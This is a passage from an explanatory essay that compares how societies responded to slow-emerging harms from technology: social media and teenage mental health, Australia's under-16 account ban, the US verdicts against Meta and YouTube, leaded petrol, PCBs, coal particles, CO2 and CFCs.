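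Members of Congress have introduced two bills to create a successor, one of which would give it subpoena power. Hanson reports that both are still in committee and will have to start over if they don't pass by January 3.

### Why transport was easier

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media has gone less well than aviation or self-driving cars. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give two reasons. People can usually trace the harm from a vehicle failure to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but harm from social media is extremely hard to trace. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. They add that competition from TikTok has pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

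The difficulty of tracing harm seems the more important reason. A century of experience with cars helped because officials counted the deaths each year, so researchers could test which changes worked. The contrast also makes transport's record look a little better than it was. Investigators found the Comet's fault only after a second crash and tests in a water tank, and the damage to Boeing's reputation after the first 737 MAX crash was not enough to ground the aircraft.

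A depressed 15-year-old who spends five hours a day on Instagram may be unhappy because of Instagram. She may also spend so long there because she is unhappy, or trouble at home may cause both. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and comparing users with non-users doesn't help much when almost every teenager is a user. Experiments in which volunteers give up an app can show cause and effect, but a girl who leaves alone may feel cut off from her friends, though she might be happier if they all left together. Volunteers also know they have left, and may report feeling better because they expect to.

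### The evidence on the young

The share of American high-school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 42 percent in 2021, and among girls from 36 to 57 percent. Smartphones and social media spread in the same years, but teenagers' lives also changed in other ways, and the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic.

Better evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early history, because the company opened its site to colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's score and the average). This was about a fifth of the effect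 of losing a job. But the students were adults, and Facebook in 2004 had none of today's endless video.

Companies have also found signs of harm themselves. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In that research, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020 in which people who stayed off Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta stopped the project and says the study's method was flawed.

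Sceptics have large surveys on their side. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, examined data on more than 350,000 young people. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of

√0.004 ≈ 0.06

on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected in 2022 that this analysis combined social media with television and girls with boys. Looking at girls and social media alone, they found correlations as high as about 0.2. That is still a correlation, so it doesn't show which came first.

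Experiments have not settled the dispute. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect close to zero. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

An average near zero can hide serious harm to a minority. If an app lowered the well-being of one teenager in 20 by a full standard deviation and did not affect the others, the average would fall by only

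1/20 × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations

which many studies would miss. The evidence makes harm to some young people likely, but it doesn't establish that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

### Australia's age limit

Australia did not wait for agreement before requiring major platforms, from December 10, 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, a maximum the government plans to double.

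The first official results appeared in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

| Under-16s in Australia | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Account ownership fell by a fifth, but use fell by only a twentieth. If everyone with an account also used it, the share of children using social media without an account rose from 33.5 to 39.4 percent. That change may do more harm than good, since many of the companies' protections for teenagers are tied to accounts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it.

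Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and similarly found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but often only had to state their age or submit a photo. Some used fake accounts or borrowed those of friends and relatives.

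The regulator blames poor age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The government compares the rule to a minimum drinking age, iTnews reports in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A drinking age can save lives even if many teenagers ignore it, so the comparison is partly fair. But researchers could count the drink-driving deaths that drinking-age laws prevented, while Australia's early figures measure social media use rather than changes in mental health, which are harder to measure. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are already moving towards similar laws.

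### The American trials

In the United States, families and state governments sued the platforms. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the families' lawyers focused on features the companies had designed, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. Car safety campaigners had similarly shifted their focus in the 1960s from bad drivers to design flaws such as rigid steering columns. But the Cornell researchers had data on the injuries that steering columns caused, and nobody has comparable data on endless feeds.

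In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

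Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise That* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on faulty science and that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects to get around Section 230. The objection to the science is weaker against the Los Angeles verdict than against claims about a whole generation, because the jurors had to decide what had happened to one person. A small average effect across millions of teenagers doesn't rule out serious harm to her.

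The largest response so far came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion. That is about a month of the company's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*). Under the proposed settlement, Meta would also set a hard daily time limit for children, stop sending them notifications during school hours, check ages more strictly and limit features such as "like" counts. Child-safety experts and former employees had long dismissed its earlier measures as superficial.

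Thousands of other lawsuits remain. The second Los Angeles trial was meant to guide them, but Meta settled with both teenagers in the case, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. The remaining defendant, Snap, settled on November 2, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The settlements give the families compensation sooner but leave fewer verdicts for higher courts to review. Meta has appealed the earlier Los Angeles verdict, and YouTube plans to do the same, so judges have yet to decide how far Section 230 protects the design of a feed.

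## Which harms stayed hidden for decades?

Leaded petrol has the best-documented history of any latent harm from these technologies. Researchers argued about it for more than fifty years, compared with roughly fifteen so far for social media and teenagers. By the time most researchers agreed that leaded petrol damaged children's brains, nearly every child in the United States had absorbed lead from car exhaust. The electricity industry also caused latent harms through the PCBs in its transformers and the fine particles from its coal plants.

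### The refinery deaths

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power and damages the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, choosing a name that left out the word "lead". Alcohol also prevented knocking, but it promised much less profit. Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis in 1921 on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

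The first warning about leaded gasoline came in 1922, before it went on sale, when a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

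In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. At least six men died at two other plants. *The New York Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at one of these, which workers called "the house of butterflies" because they kept seeing imaginary insects.

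Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on May 20 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington that lasted less than seven hours. Everyone there agreed that the factories had to become safer but disagreed about the danger to the public. A month earlier, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the poisoning would develop very gradually and that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

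### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who worked for the industry, told the conference that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable product on the basis of opinion. Historians call this the Kehoe rule. A New York doctor proposed instead that leaded petrol stay off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

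The Kehoe rule suited Ethyl whether or not the fuel was safe, as Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. The company had been right to sell the fuel if it was harmless, and proof of any harm would take many years, during which the public would bear the damage.

After the conference, a committee of seven experts studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers over about seven months. They found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel. But they warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry. Sales resumed in June 1926.

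For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol. They controlled most of the research that critics, who had to prove harm, could have used as evidence. The industry built Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university.

### No one to compare with

Kehoe's research had a serious flaw apart from its industry funding, which alone wouldn't make his findings wrong. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. Both groups excreted lead, so he concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. Critics pointed out that fumes could reach everyone in the building. He then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them, their food and their utensils. He took this as confirmation, although the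 farmers had also absorbed lead from human activity.

By the 1970s, almost no group in the United States remained unexposed to lead. In a national survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 percent of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The estimated preindustrial level was 0.016 micrograms per decilitre.

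The damage to each child was also small. A child who scores 97 on an IQ test instead of 102 seems perfectly normal, and no parent or teacher can know what the score would have been without lead. The effect is larger at the extremes. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 5 points, the share would be

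P(Z < (70 − 95) / 15) = P(Z < −1.67) ≈ 4.8 percent

where Z follows the standard bell curve. The number of people below 70 would double, and the number above 130 would fall by more than half. Even then, ordinary test results might not reveal the change, because publishers periodically reset the average score to 100.

### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead contamination by accident. He was measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from his surroundings kept contaminating the samples. He developed methods to keep the samples extremely clean, calculated that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and then measured lead in the ocean and polar ice.

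In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that Americans had at least 100 times as much lead in their blood as was natural. Kehoe had assumed that a typical level was a natural one. Patterson also estimated that natural air contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, whereas city air contained more than 1:

1 / 0.0005 = 2,000 times the natural level

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. He had shown that the lead exposure was unnatural but had not measured its effect on children.

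In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a doctor who studied child development, collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 children near Boston to measure their exposure to lead. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years. In 1979 he reported that the children with the most lead in their teeth scored about 4.5 IQ points lower than those with the least. The lead industry attacked the study and later Needleman himself, but other researchers found effects at lower and lower levels. American health officials repeatedly reduced the amount of lead they considered acceptable in a child's blood.

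| Year | Level of concern (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 60 |
| 1971 | 40 |
| 1978 | 30 |
| 1985 | 25 |
| 1991 | 10 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3.5 |

The average American child had 13.7 micrograms in 1976, well below the level of concern at the time but almost four times today's.

### Removing the lead

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972, seven years before Needleman's study. It interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing it to regulate without irrefutable evidence of harm. The official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists willing to support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Ethyl and other companies sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1976.

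An unrelated problem also helped the EPA. Carmakers were about to install catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins converters, so the new cars would need unleaded petrol regardless of what people believed about lead's effect on children's brains. In Europe, Britain pressed for unleaded petrol after a public health campaign, while Germany supported it because it wanted converters to protect its forests. Nigel Haigh, who wrote part of Needleman and Gee's account, wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

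Between 1976 and 1980, American refiners halved the lead they put in petrol, and the average person's blood lead dropped by 37 percent. The average child's level had fallen to 3.2 micrograms by 1991. The United States had stopped using leaded petrol in ordinary cars by the end of 1995, but 117 countries still used it in 2002, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

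*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found that blood lead declined in every country it examined as lead was removed from petrol. Blood lead sometimes fell without any change in petrol, as in Zagreb and Venice, so less exposure from other sources must also have helped. Hair samples from Utah show a similar long decline in lead, from as much as 100 parts per million to less than 1 in 2024, according to the University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair*. Local smelters had also closed, so the change in petrol can't account for all of that decline.

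### 824 million IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

McFarland and his co-authors started with blood tests from 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. There were no comparable surveys for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead from 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol Americans had used. They then sorted people into seven bands by childhood blood lead and multiplied the number in each band by the expected IQ loss. In the highest band, for example, the calculation is roughly

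4.7 million people × 7.4 points ≈ 35 million points

The published total of 824,097,690 lost IQ points looks far more precise than it can be. McFarland and colleagues give margins of error for the number of people in each band, but their main text gives none for the total. The people with the largest estimated losses were born before the surveys began, so their blood lead had to be predicted. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, though petrol was the main source for most of the period, but it leaves out everyone who had died by 2015, including many who grew up with leaded petrol.

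*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005) provides the expected IQ loss at each level of blood lead. It combined seven studies of children and found no safe threshold. A rise in blood lead from below 1 microgram to 10 went with a loss of about six IQ points. Children with more lead often grow up in poorer homes, which can also lower their scores, and Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, argued that the analysis did not control well enough for such differences. If she was right and lead caused only half the estimated effect, a product with a known alternative would still have caused a national loss of 412 million points, or 1.3 per person.

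Besides lowering IQ, childhood lead exposure may have damaged Americans' mental health. A later study by the same three researchers found that it had, most of all among people born from 1965 to 1980, according to Duke University's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024).

### Hidden or ignored?

The danger of leaded gasoline was publicly known in 1925. Newspapers had covered the refinery deaths, and Henderson had described how the wider harm would develop. But critics had very little evidence from ordinary streets, and researchers of the time would have struggled to measure a loss of a few IQ points across a population.

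The government could have continued the research, as its own committee had asked. If the Public Health Service had tested city and country children every few years, it might have seen their blood lead rising long before anyone could measure the effect on their intelligence. Officials ignored the early warnings, and the harm stayed hidden for the next forty years largely because the companies selling leaded gasoline also paid for the research.

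### Lead in small aircraft

Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and they account for about 70 percent of the lead that enters the air in the United States. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that these emissions endanger public health, 51 years after it first proposed limits on lead in gasoline for cars.

The final American plan for replacing leaded aviation fuel, published in July 2026, keeps 2030 as the national goal but leaves the detailed schedules unsettled (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). The FAA's deputy head called the timetable aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). Many decisions still depend on fuel tests and a second plan. Alaska has until 2032, and federal investigators are examining the likely costs and supply problems there (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas*).

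Offering unleaded fuel may not be enough to end the use of leaded fuel. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, even though it had an unleaded alternative. At about 2 grams of lead per gallon, that fuel contained roughly two tonnes of lead.

### PCBs in electrical equipment

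From about 1930, manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which insulate well and hardly burn. They used PCBs partly for safety, because ordinary transformer oil can cause a serious fire. American wiring rules let builders install PCB-filled transformers indoors with fewer precautions than oil-filled ones. But PCBs are so stable that they lasted for decades after leaking out. They also build up in body fat, so a seal accumulates PCBs from all the fish it eats, and a killer whale accumulates them from the seals it eats.

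Factory workers were the first known victims of PCBs, as they had been of leaded petrol. In the 1930s, some workers who handled PCBs and similar compounds developed severe skin disease, and a few died of liver damage. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard researcher, reported in 1937 that such compounds damaged the livers of rats. Manufacturers treated the harm as a problem confined to factories and kept selling PCBs.

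The wider contamination came to light in 1966. The Swedish chemist Sören Jensen was looking for the pesticide DDT in wildlife when he kept detecting other chemicals, which he identified as PCBs. He found them in fish, in a dead eagle, and in hair from himself, his wife and their baby daughter. He also tested old eagle feathers from a museum and found PCBs in samples from as early as 1944. Because museums had kept specimens from before the contamination, Jensen had unexposed samples for comparison, which researchers studying lead in children lacked.

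Governments then moved fairly quickly. Japan and Sweden restricted PCBs in the early 1970s. Monsanto, the main American producer, stopped making them in 1977, and a federal ban on manufacture took effect in 1979. But the world's factories had made more than a million tonnes by the time production ended, and much of it was inside equipment designed to last for decades. Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues estimated in 2018 that PCBs threatened the long-term survival of more than half the world's killer whale populations.

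Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, member countries were to stop using PCBs in equipment by 2025 and deal safely with the waste by 2028. In 2022 Lisa Melymuk and colleagues estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs remained, and that at most 30 percent of countries were on track for the 2028 deadline. Most of the material was in countries without the means to destroy it. The United States never ratified the treaty and still has PCBs in old equipment.

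### Fine particles from coal plants

People have complained about coal smoke for centuries, but the particles that do the most harm to health are too small to see. Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into fine particles in the air, often far from the chimney. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs, and they raise the risk of heart and lung disease. The link is hard to notice because a death certificate records the heart attack but not the pollution that contributed to it. Americans had used coal-fired electricity for more than a century before there was strong evidence that such particles shortened lives at ordinary American levels. That evidence came in 1993, when a study of six cities found higher death rates in the more polluted ones.

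Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, estimated that particles from coal plants caused 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 among people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. They used weather data to model where pollution from each of 480 power stations had gone, then compared exposure with death rates by postal code. Each extra microgram of coal particles per cubic metre went with a death rate about 1.25 percent higher. Average exposure in 1999 was 2.34 micrograms, so the share of deaths due to coal was roughly

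1 − 1 / 1.0125^2.34 ≈ 2.9 percent

Based on an average of about 1.75 million deaths a year among people on Medicare, coal would have caused some 50,000 deaths in that group in 1999. Henneman and colleagues estimated an average of more than 43,000 such deaths a year from 1999 to 2007. By 2020, the annual number had fallen to 1,600.

Much of the decline came from plant closures and from scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, estimated deaths fell from 640 a year to 80 after the owners installed scrubbers in 2009 and 2010. Cheap natural gas contributed to the closures.

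The total of 460,000 depends heavily on how deadly coal particles are. Henneman and colleagues estimated that they were about twice as deadly as fine particles in general, but some other studies have found no difference. With an older estimate of the risk from particles of all kinds, the total falls to 200,000. Another way of estimating exposure raises it to 790,000. An unmeasured difference between places could also explain the link between coal pollution and deaths, even if it was only fairly weakly associated with both. However, death rates fell more in places where coal pollution fell more, which makes it less likely that the result is due only to permanent differences between healthy and unhealthy areas.

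### How much a late response is worth

Supporters of the normal-technology view can fairly reply that institutions did act in the end. Blood lead in American children has fallen by more than 90 percent since the 1970s, and estimated deaths from coal particles fell by 96 percent between the early 2000s and 2020. Factories no longer make PCBs for electrical equipment. Regulators could still make a large difference decades after a harm had begun, even against rich companies that had controlled the research.

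The reply is weaker on timing. Henneman and colleagues estimate that 390,000 of the 460,000 coal deaths occurred before 2008, and their count starts in 1999, so it misses the decades when power stations emitted even more sulphur. The responses also depended partly on luck. Lead damaged catalytic converters, and Congress ordered the main cuts in sulphur from power stations in 1990 largely to stop acid rain from damaging lakes and forests.

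The adjustment lag for leaded petrol depends almost entirely on what counts as clear evidence. The figures below end in 1980, by which time Americans' blood lead levels had fallen by more than a third.

| Starting point | Years to 1980 |
|---|---|
| First warning to the Public Health Service, 1922 | 58 |
| Surgeon General's conference, 1925 | 55 |
| Patterson's measurements, 1965 | 15 |
| Needleman's study of teeth, 1979 | 1 |

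If the delay is counted from the proof Kehoe demanded, it starts no earlier than Needleman's study in 1979, and the response looks almost immediate. But the response came so soon after that study only because the EPA had refused to wait for such proof. Patterson's work in 1965 is a fairer starting point, though the resulting lag of 15 years still leaves out the four decades when hardly anyone independent was looking. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) counts from the beginning, giving two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out.

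People who grew up when cars ran on leaded petrol still carry the damage. McFarland and colleagues project that in 2030, 35 years after ordinary drivers in the United States stopped buying it, living Americans will have lost a combined 709 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure.

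## Which harms could not be undone?

A child who lost five IQ points to leaded petrol in 1968 did not regain them when lead was removed from petrol. But American children born thirty years later absorbed far less lead, so the harm was largely temporary for the country. Whether a harm is irreversible therefore depends partly on whether we are asking about a person or a society.

A harm is irreversible for the victim if they never recover from it, as with any death. It is irreversible for a society that could not undo it within a human lifetime at any reasonable cost, even after dealing with the cause. PCBs in the sea are an example, since nobody can filter an ocean. A harm is irreversible for civilization if humanity dies out or loses the means to rebuild.

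### Carbon dioxide

Power stations emit about 14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year, more than a third of the total from fossil fuels. Road vehicles emit about 6 billion, or roughly a sixth, and aircraft about 1 billion.

Scientists first warned about CO2 before most cars and power stations were built. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius, though he expected this to take thousands of years. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, estimated that burning fuel was already warming the world by 0.003°C a year. President Johnson's science advisers warned him about CO2 in November 1965, the month Ralph Nader published his book on unsafe cars. Congress passed a car safety law ten months later, but governments did not agree on a climate treaty until 1992, and it set no binding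 limits on emissions.

The delay matters more for CO2 than for car crashes because warming depends on the total that people have ever emitted. Land and ocean have taken up 49 percent of recent emissions, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of it, and these effects roughly cancel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, puts the result at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. For road transport, that means

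6 / 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.003°C a year

Today's road traffic alone adds about as much warming each year as Callendar attributed to all the world's fuel in 1938. This warming accumulates, and forty years at this rate would add about 0.1°C. When a country halves its road deaths, the harm falls by half that same year, but if the world halved its CO2 emissions, the warming from CO2 would continue at about half the speed. Even if emissions stopped, the temperature would probably stay roughly level for centuries instead of falling.

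*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) reports that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade. CO2 emissions, at roughly 42 billion tonnes a year from all sources, including deforestation, account for about 0.19°C of the warming per decade. Other greenhouse gases and cleaner air also contribute. Sulphur particles reflect sunlight, so the scrubbers that saved lives downwind of coal plants also removed some of the cooling that had masked the warming.

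Governments and companies have slowed the growth in emissions. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) reports that total CO2 emissions rose by 0.3 percent a year over the last decade, compared with 1.7 percent a year in the decade before. Forty economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing, up from 22, though they produce only about a quarter of the world's fossil CO2. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) gives projected warming by 2100 as 2.6°C, down from about 4°C before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Some of the recent improvement in such projections comes from changes in method, according to CSIRO.

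Fossil CO2 emissions should fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the fall is partly due to the conflict with Iran, which has cut oil use, and clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline. Total CO2 emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, to a projected 43.3 billion tonnes. The table gives CSIRO's estimates of how much more CO2 people can emit before warming passes each level.

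| Warming limit | CO2 left to emit (billion tonnes) | Years at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | Under 4 |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 12 |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 24 |

In principle, people could undo the warming by taking CO2 back out of the air. To lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree, they would have to remove about

0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 222 billion tonnes

Undoing about 0.1°C of warming by filtering CO2 from the air would cost $22 trillion, nearly a fifth of the world's annual output, even at $100 a tonne, which is far less than companies now charge. Undoing all 1.37°C of warming this way would cost about $300 trillion. So societies cannot reverse the warming at today's prices, although much cheaper removal could change that.

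Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet sooner and for much less money. But the CO2 would remain, and if the spraying stopped, the warming would return within years.

Some of the damage would remain even if the temperature came down. Extinct species would not return. Ice sheets respond slowly to warming, so the IPCC expects the sea to rise by two to three metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C. According to IGCC (2026), a brief for policymakers, the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has more than doubled in two decades. Most of the extra heat goes into the oceans.

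### The ozone layer

Early electric refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded petrol, led the search for a safer coolant for Frigidaire, a General Motors company. His team chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and car air conditioners. CFCs were safe indoors because they are so stable, but that stability also made them dangerous after they escaped, as it did with PCBs.

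Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out the danger in 1974. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
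- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. Molina and Rowland calculated that one chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before a different reaction removed it.

At that point, nobody had measured a loss of ozone from CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol in 1925. The United States government had waited for such evidence with leaded petrol, but it banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Canada, Sweden and Norway imposed similar bans. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, though it required no cuts in CFCs.

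Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that chlorine was causing the hole. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended almost all production, in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010.

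This is the best case in the history of these technologies for acting on theory, but it has limits. Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, and sales for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics kept growing, so world production in the mid-1980s was about as high as it had been in 1974. Molina and Rowland also did not predict the worst of the damage. They expected a gradual loss of ozone around the world, but the hole over Antarctica forms because chlorine reacts on the surfaces of icy clouds there.

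*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses climate models to estimate when scientists could first have detected ozone loss if they had had modern instruments from 1950. The estimate is 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The harm therefore went unnoticed for about 17 years before anyone thought to look for it in 1974.

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce those as well.

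The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The official 2022 assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that tracks the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century.

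The ozone layer could recover later than expected. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 percent and estimate that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives the new date as about 2073. That seems to be when chlorine in the stratosphere returns to its 1980 level, which happens later than ozone recovery outside the polar regions. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the official projection for chlorine had already moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment.

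*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that ambitious growth in launches would reduce the world's ozone by about 0.29 percent, roughly as much as a decade of recovery has added.

Someone born in 1996, when rich countries stopped making CFCs, would be 70 in 2066, around when the Antarctic ozone hole should close. The hole is therefore close to irreversible for a society, while the smaller ozone losses elsewhere should mostly recover within a lifetime. The skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light has caused are irreversible only for the victims.

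### Cities built around cars

Between the 1950s and the 1970s, American highway building forced more than a million people from their homes. Planners also required shops and flats to provide parking, and kept houses far from workplaces. Although a city can change these rules quickly, the buildings put up under them last for decades.

The urban planner Alain Bertaud compared Atlanta with Barcelona, which had about as many people in 1990.

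| City, 1990 | People (millions) | Built-up area (square kilometres) | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2.5 | 4,280 | 580 |
| Barcelona | 2.8 | 162 | 17,300 |

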